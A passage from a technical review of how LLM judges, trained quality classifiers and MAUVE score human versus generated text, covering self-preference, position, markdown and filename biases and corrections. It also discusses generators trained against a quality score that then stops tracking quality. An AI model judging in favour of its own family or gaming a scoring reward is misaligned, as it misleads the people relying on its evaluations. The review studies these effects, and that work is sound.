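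The readers and the judge disagreed less about creativity than one might infer from the p-values (.569 for the readers and .004 for the judge). The gap was 0.11 points for the readers and 0.10 for the judge. The judge's gap was significant because its ratings hardly varied. It gave every generated story a 5, the maximum, and since the human stories averaged 4.90, the gap couldn't have been larger than 0.10. The judge's novelty ratings were further below the maximum, and its gap there was 0.70, compared with 0.15 for the readers.

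The ceiling also hides differences among the generated stories. All 100 got top marks on six of the 11 qualities, so the judge's ratings on those six didn't distinguish between the five models. The prompt may have contributed to this, because it defined a 5 as clear and strong evidence of the quality, which a competent story can easily provide. Ratings of the human stories varied more, but the judge's ranking of them was only weakly related to the readers', with a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise.

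The readers' results have limits too. Each story received just over two ratings on average, and the two groups of stories answered different prompts. About 91% of the readers were native Italian speakers, and those who chose to read in Italian saw the human stories translated by Gemini 3 Pro. The translation may have made the two groups of stories seem more alike.

In *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the judge reversed the experts' ranking of human and machine drafts. The team recruited 105 researchers who had written AI papers to compare pairs of anonymous literature reviews on topics they knew. The experts chose the human draft in 77% of the human-versus-machine comparisons that had a clear winner (696 of 904). The judge, Qwen3-235B, then compared the drafts in a sample of 500 pairs.

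Zhao and colleagues converted the choices into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. For overall usefulness, the experts' choices rated human drafts at 1,669 and the best AI system, GPT-5.2, at 1,449, which means the human draft would win about 78% of the time. The judge's choices reversed the order, with human drafts at 310 and GPT-5.2 at 2,490. Taken literally, that lead means odds of about 280,000 to 1, which 500 pairs can't establish. Elo ratings become extreme when one side wins nearly every time, so the reversal is better evidence than the size of the lead.

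The judge ranked the nine AI systems almost exactly as the experts did, with a rank correlation of 0.97 between its ranking and theirs. The correlation falls to 0.64 when the human drafts are included. Both figures are recalculated from the published ratings; the paper itself reports 0.467 for the full comparison. Someone who validated the judge only on generated reviews would have missed the weaker agreement on the full comparison.

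The judge's ranking of the AI systems differs from the experts' in two places. In each, the judge, a Qwen model, ranked a Qwen system one place higher than the experts did, moving it past a rival. The experts had rated those systems so closely that this could be chance, but other experiments have tested the pattern directly.

### Preference for the judge's own family

Self-preference is easiest to see when a judge compares its own answer with another model's. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) tested eight judges on conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. GPT-4 agreed with voters 94% of the time when they had preferred its own answer, but only 42% of the time when they had preferred the other model's. This gap of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight judges.

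Evaluators often avoid this problem by using a judge that wrote none of the texts, but the judge may still favour other models from the same developer. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested this with a crossed design, in which every judge rates every candidate. They had four families of open models each answer 194 prompts. A judge from each family then compared every pair of answers to each prompt in both orders, making 9,312 judgments in total. Each judge saw answers from its own family, but none that it had written itself.

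Let P(j, c) be the support that judge family j gives candidate family c, meaning the share of comparisons that c wins, with ties counting as half. Awuni and colleagues split it into three parts:

P(j, c) = 0.5 + b_c + γ_jc

Here b_c is the candidate's general strength and γ_jc is any extra support from that particular judge. The obvious way to measure a family's bias is to compare the support its judge gives its own family with the support the same judge gives the other three. But a strong family deserves more support than the others, so b_c distorts that comparison. The corrected measure holds the candidate fixed and compares the judges:

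| Candidate family | Support from own family's judge | Average support from the other three judges | Corrected difference | Obvious but misleading difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 | 0.160 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 | 0.06 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 | 0.06 |
| Yi 1.5 | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 | −0.004 |

Qwen looks heavily biased and Yi looks fair under the misleading measure, but they favour their own families equally under the corrected one. All four families have a significant preference for their own, averaging 6.7 percentage points. This average depends partly on which judges are included, since it falls to 3.7 points without Qwen.

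### Familiar wording

Judges may favour their own family because its wording is familiar to them. Wataoka and colleagues proposed this in an early 2024 version of their paper, measuring familiarity as low perplexity. Five of the six open models they tested were more likely to choose an answer the lower its perplexity was relative to the other answer's, and four of them showed this tendency more strongly than human voters did. For most of these judges, it made little difference whether they or another model had written the familiar answer. But GPT-4's perplexities weren't available, so the explanation remains untested for GPT-4, which had the strongest self-preference.

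If a judge favors familiar text, it should favor generated text in general over human text. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025), Llama-3.1-8B had a median perplexity of 1.32 on its own answers to a set of questions, 2.60 on other models' answers and 7.04 on human answers. By this measure, other models' answers were much closer to the model's own than human answers were.

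Awuni and colleagues recorded how predictable each answer was to each judge. The typical token had a probability of about 0.50 when the answer came from the judge's own model family and 0.25 when it didn't. Adding predictability to their regression cut the same-family coefficient by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, which was still significant. An answer could be both easier to predict and better, so the 61% doesn't measure the share of the preference that familiarity causes. They also measured predictability over only the first 400 characters of each answer.

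Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, found that perplexity also only partly explains another preference. Most of the judges they tested favoured English answers over answers in other languages when the question was in English. In the judge they describe in most detail, the correlation between the difference in perplexity and the strength of preference was only −0.3 to −0.4. At equal perplexity, the language of the answer still affected preference, especially for languages with little training data such as Yoruba. The study doesn't compare human with generated text, but it shows that controlling for perplexity may not remove a judge's preference.

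Readers also slightly prefer predictable text. In Tutone and colleagues' data, readers' ratings of effectiveness correlated at −0.23 with perplexity. A judge's preference for predictable text is therefore a bias only to the extent that it exceeds that of the readers it stands in for.

### Markdown, length and order

Models often format their answers in markdown, with headings, bold type and bullet points, while people writing for a forum or an exam mostly don't. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five judges 50 pairs of answers with the same content, one in markdown and one in plain prose. Another 50 pairs set an answer against a version about 2.8 times as long that added wording but no new facts. The scores below are the share of pairs in which the judge chose the markdown or longer version, minus the share in which it chose the other:

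| Judge | Markdown | Longer version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Markdown can make an answer easier to read, so Soumik also asked two people to judge 30 of the formatting pairs. They chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, and the other four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time, 17 to 40 points more often than the people did. With 30 pairs, a 17-point gap is about five pairs and could be chance, but a 40-point gap is twelve pairs and is less likely to be.

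The preference for length is less consistent. Three judges favoured the padded answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter ones. When the shorter answer was a truncated copy that left out content, all five judges chose the complete one at least 88% of the time. An evaluator therefore needs to test a judge before assuming that it rewards length or correcting for it.

Studies disagree about how much the order of two texts affects a judge's verdict. Soumik showed judges two identical answers and found that the preference for either position was at most 0.04. Awuni and colleagues showed judges pairs of different answers in both orders, and 55.4% of the verdicts reversed when the answers were swapped (78.8% for the Gemma judge). A judge can easily declare a tie between identical texts, so Soumik's test may miss a position preference that appears when two different texts are close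 in quality. The studies also used different judges, and those of Awuni and colleagues belong to older model families.

Random inconsistency can't explain a reversal rate above 50%. If a judge picks answer A over answer B with probability p each time, whichever comes first, its two verdicts conflict with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 0.5. If the judge ignores the content and picks the first answer with probability q, the winner changes with probability q² + (1 − q)². Gemma's 78.8% would fit a judge that picks the first answer about 88% of the time.

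Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the verdicts cancels the effect of position. It also produces a tie whenever the verdict reverses with the order, so a judge that mostly follows the order will seem to have few other preferences. When Awuni and colleagues kept only the pairs with consistent verdicts, the average family preference rose from 6.7 to 21.1 points. Those pairs are a selected group and came disproportionately from the more stable judges, so the higher figure isn't a better estimate.

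### Pairwise choices and single ratings

The same preference can look large or small depending on whether the judge rates texts one at a time or chooses between pairs, because a win rate measures how often one group is preferred rather than the size of the difference. For example, if a judge would rate every generated text 4.9 and every human text 4.8, single ratings would show a gap of 0.1, but the generated texts would win every pairwise comparison.

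Schaffelder and Gatt used two Llama models to judge summaries of 100 news articles. Each article had its original human summary and summaries from four models. Each judge compared every pair in both orders, and a summary's score was the probability that the judge assigned to choosing it. The generated summaries scored 0.558 higher than the human ones with the 8B judge and 0.620 higher with the 70B judge.

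The scores in each pair add up to 1, so the average over all five authors must be 0.5. If generated summaries average 0.620 more than human ones, the human average is 0.5 − (4/5) × 0.620 = 0.004, which means human summaries had almost no chance of winning a comparison. The average could be this low even if the human summaries were only slightly worse by the judge's criteria each time. No people rated the summaries, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the preference was deserved.

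Single ratings show how large a difference is, but they are prone to ceilings, as in Tutone and colleagues' data. Before the main comparison, an evaluator can try both formats on a small sample and check that the single ratings spread across enough of the scale.

### The same text under different filenames

A judge can give the same text different ratings. In *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), Popov tested this on four texts he had written and never put online: an overview of junior chess in Wales, an assignment for a teaching certificate, an exam answer on an economic model by Cournot, and part of a popular book. He chose texts that weren't very good so that ratings would have room to rise. Three judges rated the writing quality of each text from 0 to 10.

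Each text appeared under six filenames. One was just "Document.md", and the others added "from" and a name: Sergey, Chen, ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Every judge rated every combination of text and filename 152 times in separate conversations, for a total of 10,944 ratings. The table gives the average change relative to "Document.md", worked out from the comparisons that Popov reports:

| Name added to the filename | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
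|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey | +0.12 | +0.25 | +0.09 |
| Chen | +0.12 | +0.20 | +0.03 |
| The judge's own family | −0.06 | +0.18 | −0.13 |
| A rival family (average of two) | −0.02 | +0.28 | −0.18 |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon gave lower ratings to files with a model's name than to files with a person's name. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rated files with a model's name the same, on average, as the file with the name "Sergey". It appears to favor model names in Popov's main test, which compares them with the average of "Sergey" and no name, but almost entirely because it gave low ratings to the file with no name.

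These averages are small, but the effects on single texts were larger and sometimes cancelled each other out. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rated the exam answer 0.75 points higher with its own family's name than with a rival's, but the book excerpt 0.56 points lower. Its average self-preference across the four texts was −0.10. The largest difference between two filenames for one text was 0.85 points, also for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the book excerpt. That is 44% of the gap between the texts it rated highest and lowest on average.

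The way the text reached the judge mattered even more. OpenRouter, the service Popov used, removed the names of uploaded files, so he put the filename and the text in the prompt. He then tried other routes with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the exam answer:

| How the judge received the text | No name | "Claude" in the filename |
|---|---|---|
| In the prompt, through OpenRouter | 3.56 | 4.25 |
| In the prompt, through Claude's own software | 5.57 | 5.58 |
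| As an uploaded file, through Claude's own software | 4.77 | 4.49 |

The same model rated the same words two points higher when it received them through a different route. Adding the model's own name raised the rating by 0.69 in one setting and lowered it by 0.28 in another. Popov attributes the change between routes to different tools and surrounding context. This was an exploratory test with one judge and one text, so it can't show how common such large shifts are. Still, an evaluator shouldn't paste the human texts into a prompt and upload the generated ones as files, because the difference in route could affect the scores.

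Popov's second study used generated texts. Three models, one from each judge's family, wrote a text for each of 30 briefs, and the judges rated the 90 texts under eight filenames, 12 times each. This time, all three judges rated files with a model's name 0.11 to 0.13 points lower than files with a person's name. When a text came from the judge's own family, putting that family's name in the filename instead of a rival's raised the rating by 0.16 points for Gemini 4 Argon and by about 0.02 for the others.

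Popov also estimated how much of the filename effect was the same for every text. This share was about 63% for GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon but only 18% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Subtracting a fixed correction for each name would therefore leave most of Claude's filename effect in place. Removing the names is easier and more reliable.

Tutone and colleagues gave their judge no filenames or other labels, so filenames can't explain its preference for generated stories. Popov's results also suggest that filenames that reveal the source would tend to bias a judge towards the human texts.

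### Bias or recognition of better writing

A judge that rates generated text higher may be right. Tutone and colleagues' readers also gave the generated stories higher averages on 10 of the 11 qualities, although most of the differences were small. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in the readers' creativity ratings runs from about −0.14 to 0.36, so the generated stories could have a modest real advantage. Zhao and colleagues' experts clearly disagreed with the judge about literature reviews, but they may have disliked the style of machine prose. The human reviewers in Sharma and colleagues' peer-review study may have disliked it too.

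#### Tasks with checkable answers

Questions with known answers can separate a judge's preference for one kind of text from its ability to recognise the better text. Zhou and colleagues gave judges multiple-choice questions with one correct and one incorrect answer. In half of the comparisons, the correct answer was in English and the incorrect one was in another language. In the other half, the languages were swapped. A judge that responded only to correctness would be equally accurate in both halves. When the question was in English, most judges were more accurate if the correct answer was also in English, so at least part of their preference for English answers was a bias.

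The same design would work for human and generated answers. If a judge picks the correct answer 90% of the time when a model wrote it and 70% of the time when a person did, the 20-point difference is evidence of bias, provided that the errors are equally easy to spot in both cases. The design requires an answer key, so it can't be used for tasks such as writing a short story.

Awuni and colleagues cite research by Chen and colleagues (2025), which used verifiable tasks and found that some self-preference reflects better answers. A judge's preference for its own answers can therefore be partly bias and partly correct recognition of quality.

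#### Independent ratings

When there is no answer key, researchers compare the judge's choices with ratings from another source. Wataoka and colleagues compared GPT-4's choices with human votes to get their figure of 0.52. But votes are noisy, and noise alone can produce a large figure when one model is much stronger than its rivals.

Suppose GPT-4's answer was really better in 95% of the pairs, and voters picked the worse answer 8% of the time. Voters would then prefer GPT-4's answer in about 88% of the pairs, which matches the data. A perfect judge would agree with nearly all of those votes, but with only 38% of the votes for the other model, because most of those would be mistakes. The gap between these two rates would be measured as a "self-preference" of 0.62, more than the 0.52 measured for GPT-4. The real error rate is unknown, so the 0.52 could reflect bias, noise or both.

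Awuni and colleagues used human ratings as a control. Two annotators agreed on which answer was better in 266 of 400 pairs, and 248 of those pairs could be matched to verdicts from all four judges. On these pairs, the same-family coefficient was 0.370 without controlling for the human verdict and 0.382 with the control. The quality differences the annotators saw therefore don't explain the same-family preference, but small differences can't be ruled out because the annotators agreed on only two-thirds of the pairs.

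Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, measured self-preference by comparing answers of similar quality. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored answers by 20 models from 0 to 10, and the team paired answers whose average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each model's self-preference was how often it chose its own answer in both presentation orders, minus how often it consistently chose a given answer when neither was its own. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74.1% of the time, against a baseline of 43.4%, for a self-preference of +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19.3% of the time, against a baseline of 42.2%, for a self-preference of −0.229.

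Eight of the 20 models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed almost no preference. This weakens the idea that every judge is biased towards itself. But the paired answers may not be equal in quality, because the two scoring models typically differed by 0.38 points on the same answer. And because the quality scores came from language models, a preference that all models share would have gone unnoticed.

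#### Crossed judges and generators

A crossed design needs no outside ratings, because the judges serve as controls for one another. Popov's second study used one, with "Document.md" as the filename. He predicted each judge's rating of its own family's texts from the judge's general strictness and the other judges' ratings of those texts. GPT-6.1 Sol rated its own family's texts 0.34 points higher than predicted and Gemini 4 Argon 0.55 points higher, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 rated its own 0.28 points lower. Yang and colleagues, using a different method, also found that an earlier Claude model underrated its own answers.

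This design can't settle whether judges are biased against human text. If Awuni and colleagues had included human answers as a fifth candidate, no judge would have come from the same family as that candidate, so there would have been none to compare with the others. A bias against human text shared by all the judges would have lowered b_c, the candidate's general strength, and been indistinguishable from lower quality. Shared preferences are plausible. On overall usefulness, Zhao and colleagues found that two judges from different developers agreed with each other 75% of the time, but the Qwen judge agreed with the experts only 61% of the time. Separating bias against human text from a real difference in quality requires an answer key or human readers.

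### Which corrections work

Soumik compared several ways of prompting a judge on two benchmarks. MT-Bench contains ordinary model answers with human preferences. In LLMBar, one answer is clearly better and the other has superficial appeal. The combined method asks the judge to score five criteria and reason step by step, shows the pair in both orders, and declares a tie if the verdicts conflict. The table gives agreement with the human preference or the known better answer:

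| Judge | MT-Bench, simple prompt | MT-Bench, combined method | LLMBar, simple prompt | LLMBar, both orders | LLMBar, step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 70.0% | 87.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 78.5% | 83.0% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 60.0% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 65.5% | 83.5% | 76.0% | 83.5% |
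| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 62.3% | 76.4% |

On MT-Bench, the combined method helped Claude and Gemini Flash considerably, and probably Llama, but made almost no difference to the other two judges. On LLMBar, using both orders lowered agreement for every judge, because conflicting verdicts became ties, and a tie is always wrong when one answer is clearly better. These ties are a problem when the goal is to pick a winner in each pair. In a comparison of group averages, a tie counts as half a win for each side, so using both orders is still the right way to cancel the effect of position.

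A judge's agreement can improve while a particular bias remains. The combined method raised Claude's agreement on MT-Bench by 11.5 points, but it also raised Claude's bias toward markdown from 0.68 to 0.73. Step-by-step reasoning alone reduced that bias to 0.49, which is still large. Putting both samples into the same plain layout before scoring is more dependable than any of these prompts.

Yang and colleagues asked judges to choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and took the majority verdict. This was meant to make a familiar style less likely to affect every criterion at once. The method reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% among the models with a strong bias. A reduction of that size would lower LongCat-Flash-Chat's self-preference from 0.307 to about 0.21.

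Examples from experts had a larger effect in *LitReview Arena*. Zhao and colleagues showed the judge earlier comparisons with similar topics or structure, along with research suggestions from human-written reviews. The judge's correlation with the experts rose from 0.467 to 0.792 on overall usefulness and from 0.430 to 0.842 on research suggestions. The method also worked better than using the same number of randomly chosen examples, so the choice of examples mattered. However, because the suggestions came only from human drafts, the judge may have partly learned to recognise what human suggestions look like, which would also improve agreement with experts who usually prefer them.

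Schaffelder and Gatt tried further training instead. After they fine-tuned the 8B Llama judge on human answers, its preference for generated summaries fell from 0.558 to −0.013, and its self-preference from 0.258 to −0.013. The 70B judge's preference for generated summaries fell only from 0.620 to 0.498. The 8B judge's near-zero scores don't show that its judgments improved, because it now chose every author's summaries about half the time, as random guessing would. Any test of a correction should therefore include some pairs with an obvious winner, to check that the judge can still tell good text from bad.

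Using judges from several model families reduces the influence of any one family. Awuni and colleagues found that 18.5% of outcomes changed when the panel went from a balanced set of four families to a set in which a judge shared a family with one of the candidates. Ideally, no judge should come from the same family as the model that generated the texts. But a panel can't remove a preference that all its members share, so adding models doesn't replace human readers.

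An evaluator can check whether such a preference remains by having readers rate a random sample of both the human and the generated texts, with names removed and in the same layout the judge sees. If the gap between the judge's scores for human and generated texts is clearly wider than the gap between the readers' scores, the difference between the two gaps estimates the judge's bias relative to those readers, and the evaluator can use the same ratings to correct the judge's averages. The readers should be the kind the claim is about, since the two groups of readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment disagreed.

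## Scoring with trained quality classifiers and whole-collection measures

Many of the small quality classifiers that filter web text learn from ratings from a large judge model. If the judge overrates generated text, the classifier probably will too.

### Where the labels come from

*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes how the developers built the FineWeb-Edu classifier. Llama-3-70B-Instruct rated 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, adding points for each criterion a page met. The developers then fitted a linear regression that predicts a page's rating from its embedding.

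With FineWeb-Edu's cut-off of 3, the classifier had an F1 of 82% on 50,000 pages held out from training. The test used Llama's ratings as the correct answers, so the 82% measures how well the classifier reproduces Llama's ratings, not whether those ratings were right.

The prompt shaped the ratings too. The developers told Llama to focus on primary- and middle-school knowledge because they didn't want it to favour highly technical pages. The resulting filter scores pages about education and history higher than those about business, entertainment and travel. An evaluator who compared generated history lessons with human business news could therefore find a score gap even if both were equally well written. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) applies the same method to German web pages, with 500,000 labels from a newer Llama model.

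Other classifiers get their labels from curated sources, as OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 did. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show what such a classifier measures. If it separates a trusted collection from ordinary web text as well as possible, a text x gets the score

s(x) = p_T(x) / ( p_T(x) + p_W(x) )

where p_T(x) is the text's probability in the trusted collection and p_W(x) its probability on the web. A text can score highly just because it is rare on the web. Suppose tutorials make up 20% of the trusted collection and 10% of the web, while worked exercises make up 2% and 0.1%. Tutorials score 0.67 and exercises 0.95, although the trusted collection has ten times as many tutorials.

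The trusted collection can also contain generated text. The one used for DCLM, a filtered web dataset, included Reddit explanations and OpenHermes, which consists mostly of answers by GPT-4. A classifier trained on those examples may score text higher just for resembling GPT-4's style.

Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that these scores reflect similarity in style or subject more than quality. They reason that if a score measures quality, a model trained on high-scoring text should predict even low-scoring text better than a model trained on low-scoring text does. This happened with mixtures of clean and dirty documents, but not with text the classifiers had selected. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) similarly acknowledges that its classifiers may have learned shared formatting, such as Wikipedia markup.

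### Rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested how much presentation affects the score. They had Qwen2.5-72B rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information the same, and scored both versions with three classifiers:

| Mean score | FineWeb-Edu | NemoCurator Mixtral | NemoCurator Nemotron |
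|---|---|---|---|
| Original pages | 1.19 | 1.17 | 1.18 |
| Rewritten pages | 1.49 | 1.60 | 1.59 |

The average FineWeb-Edu score rose in all 26 subject areas. About 6% of the pages (7% according to the abstract) went from a score of 2 or less to one that passes the filter.

In this experiment, a model rewrote human pages, nominally keeping their content, and the mean FineWeb-Edu score rose by 0.30. The rise could come from the encyclopedic style, more fluent prose or the removal of menus and other clutter. A placebo rewrite, such as turning each page into a tidy blog post, would help separate these causes.

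The labels are part of the problem. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked students to rate 100 pages using the criteria in the FineWeb-Edu prompt, with three students per page. Their ratings averaged 0.77 points below those of Llama 3.1 70B. The sample favoured pages whose scores had changed most after rewriting, so the gap on typical pages may be smaller.

### The high score of a synthetic corpus

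SYNTH is a collection of almost 80 billion tokens that language models generated from about 58,700 Wikipedia articles. Much of it consists of questions with reasoning and answers. Its developers, in *It's All Training* (2026), used the FineWeb-Edu classifier to score 100 English documents from each of six collections:

| Collection | 95% confidence interval | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| SYNTH | 2.10–2.35 | 2.23 |
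| Nemotron-CC, high-quality part | 1.56–1.88 | 1.72 |
| FineWiki (Wikipedia) | 1.49–1.79 | 1.64 |
| Common Corpus | 1.36–1.62 | 1.49 |
| FinePDFs | 1.19–1.49 | 1.34 |
| FineWeb (web pages) | 1.09–1.33 | 1.21 |

SYNTH's lead is unlikely to be due to chance, since its interval doesn't overlap with any other. But SYNTH also differs from the other collections in subject and format. Its developers started mainly from the articles that Wikipedia's editors list as most important, whereas FineWiki also includes articles on minor footballers and small villages. Scoring SYNTH's source articles would show how much of its 0.59-point lead over FineWiki comes from the choice of subjects. The classifier may also give higher educational scores to text in a question-and-answer format.

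SYNTH had already ranked first with another quality model, Propella-1, and the developers ran this test to rule out a simple preference for encyclopedic style. FineWiki's third place is fair evidence that such a preference can't fully explain the rankings, but the Wikipedia-style rewrites suggest it could still explain some of SYNTH's lead.

The classifier accepts at most 512 tokens at a time. In *Documents in fineweb dataset may exceed max context length of this classifier*, divonysus asked about longer pages, and the classifier's developers replied that they truncate them. *It's All Training* instead averages the scores of up to four windows from the first 2,048 tokens. This covers more of each document, but the averages don't show how much of SYNTH the original filter would have kept.

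### When the score is also the training target

Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, trained a small model to turn web text into new training material. It either reworded a document or reformatted it, for example as questions and answers. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce outputs that earn a higher reward:

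reward = quality + faithfulness to the source + 3 · usefulness to the model in training

The quality term is the overall score from DataMan, a small language model tuned to rate text. They then used DataMan again to evaluate the results on 1,000 documents that the generator hadn't seen during reward training:

| | Reworded | Reformatted |
|---|---|---|
| Original documents | 3.28 | 3.28 |
| Generator before reward training | 4.10 | 4.04 |
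| Generator after reward training | 4.26 | 4.19 |

The reported score is therefore the quality reward itself, measured on new documents. Using new documents shows that the generator didn't just memorise good rewrites, but it can't reveal a flaw in DataMan.

Rewording raised the mean by 0.82 points before any reward training, though, and reward training added only 0.16. The first increase may reflect real improvements, such as the removal of stray web text, or it may reflect a general preference for model-written prose.

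DataMan scores a text without access to its source document. Before reward training, a faithfulness classifier accepted only 34.8% of the reformatted texts, yet their average DataMan score was 4.04. After training, the classifier accepted 96.1%, but the average score rose only to 4.19. DataMan's score is therefore a poor guide to whether a text is faithful to its source.

The faithfulness classifier had also supplied part of the reward, so Yu and Xiong added an independent check based on the names in each text. Name recall was above 80% in 62% of the untrained generator's texts and 76% of the trained generator's. Names are only part of faithfulness, so the two measures aren't directly comparable, but the improvement was much smaller on the measure that the generator hadn't been trained to raise.

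#### Why optimising a score weakens it as evidence

A score can be written as S = Q + E, where Q is quality and E is whatever else the scorer rewards. Suppose Q and E vary independently across a generator's outputs, with standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.3. The standard deviation of S is then 0.5. If a developer generates 16 texts and keeps the one with the highest score, S rises by 0.89 on average, of which 0.57 comes from quality and 0.32 from E.

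Reinforcement learning can make this worse because it may lead the generator to produce texts for which the score no longer tracks quality. Generative perplexity has the same weakness. When Yu and Xiong left out the faithfulness reward, the average similarity between reworded texts and their originals fell from 0.68 before reward training to 0.52. With all three rewards, it rose to 0.75.

### Evidence that doesn't come from the scorer

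The most direct way to test whether a text makes good training material is to train models on it. Yu and Xiong trained models with 1.1 billion parameters and compared their average accuracy on nine tasks. A model trained repeatedly on the same 2.2 billion tokens of original text reached 51.7%. Adding generated versions of that text raised the average to 55.8%, while a model trained on fresh web text throughout reached 55.6%.

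The generated text was clearly useful when original text was scarce. But fresh web text worked about as well, so the result doesn't show that generated text is better in general, even if the DataMan scores might suggest it is. The quality reward seemed to help, since leaving it out lowered accuracy from 50.3% to 47.9% in a smaller model.

SYNTH's developers trained three identical 600-million-parameter models on different datasets. The model trained on SYNTH answered 42.2% of multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 26.1% for the one trained on FineWiki and 25.1% for the one trained on educational PDFs. Guessing would give about 25%. SYNTH contains multiple-choice exercises, which could explain part of the difference. The developers gave the other two models extra training in answering questions, but this added only about 0.2% to the computation used to train them.

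However, in an outside comparison of models trained on eight existing datasets, including SYNTH, *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) found that DCLM, a dataset of filtered web pages, came first. SYNTH's advantage therefore depends on which web text it is compared with and on how researchers train and test the models.

*DataPrep-Bench* (2026) turns this kind of check into a benchmark. It tests whether quality scores can predict how well a model will perform after fine-tuning on each candidate dataset. Even a score that passes this test only predicts how useful the text is for training, so a claim that people would prefer to read the text still has to be tested with readers.

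### Reversing a scorer's preference

A scorer's preference for generated text might come from its design or from its training data. Xion and Nejdl (2026) separated these two causes in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* using retrievers, models that score how relevant a passage is to a search query. They mixed human passages with Llama 2 rewrites of them and recorded which version ranked first. They then fine-tuned copies of the retrievers on different texts.

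The table shows results for NQ320K, a set of search questions. Each figure is the percentage of questions for which the correct human passage ranked first, minus the percentage for which its generated counterpart did:

| Retriever | Before fine-tuning | After human passages | After generated passages | After MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | +3.9 | +27.1 | −14.6 | −6.6 |
| E5-Base | +13.5 | +8.7 | −1.1 | −2.1 |
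| AugTriever Hybrid TQGen+ | −14.1 | +7.6 | +4.6 | +0.7 |
| AugTriever Hybrid All | −17.8 | +5.0 | −0.6 | −0.5 |

All four retrievers favoured human passages less after training on generated text than after training on human text. Contriever strongly preferred human passages after training on human text and generated passages after training on generated text. The paper reports these results as +96.4 and −49.7, each calculated by dividing the difference between the two percentages by their average. The reversal was slight for two other retrievers, and AugTriever Hybrid TQGen+ preferred human passages either way. Each retriever's design stayed the same, so the training text must have caused the change.

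Retrievers trained on human text don't always rank it above generated text. On SciFact, a smaller set of scientific claims, three of the four retrievers still ranked generated passages first more often after training on human ones. Three of the four also did so on NQ320K after training on MS MARCO, a standard training set that predates ChatGPT.

Predictability didn't explain the pattern. Xion and Nejdl checked how often the passage that was more predictable to the retriever also received the higher relevance score. This happened about 50% of the time or less, and 42.2% of the time for Contriever on SciFact. However, to measure predictability they had to attach a word-prediction layer from another model, and that layer may not work well with a fine-tuned retriever.

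These results are about relevance rather than quality, so they don't show how biased quality classifiers are. A developer could run the same experiment on a quality classifier by training it once on human-written examples of good text and once on generated ones. If the score gap between the human and generated texts being compared changes sign, it depends more on the training examples than on those texts.

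### How MAUVE compares two collections

Krishna Pillutla and colleagues introduced MAUVE in 2021. The calculation has four steps:

1. Run every text through a language model, usually GPT-2, and keep the embedding at the last token.
2. Pool the embeddings from both collections and group them into k clusters.
3. Calculate the share of each collection that falls in each cluster. Call the human shares P and the generated shares Q.
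4. Compare P and Q with mixtures of the two, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, for values of λ between 0 and 1.

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P‖R) = Σ P_j · log(P_j / R_j), which is zero when P and R are the same. Each λ gives one point on a curve, with coordinates exp(−5·KL(Q‖R)) and exp(−5·KL(P‖R)). The MAUVE score is the area under that curve.

Suppose human texts split 50–50 between two clusters and generated texts split 80–20. An equal mixture of the two collections splits 65–35, and the divergence from this mixture is 0.054 for the generated texts and 0.047 for the human texts. These values give the point (0.76, 0.79) on the curve. Identical collections would give (1, 1), and collections with no cluster in common would give about (0.03, 0.03).

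The score depends on sample size because random samples fill the clusters unevenly. With k clusters and n texts in each sample, chance produces a divergence from the equal mixture of about (k − 1)/(4n). With 500 clusters, both coordinates fall from 1 to about 0.88 at 5,000 texts per sample and to roughly 0.73 at 2,000. An evaluator should therefore calculate MAUVE between two human samples of the same size and use that score as the practical maximum.

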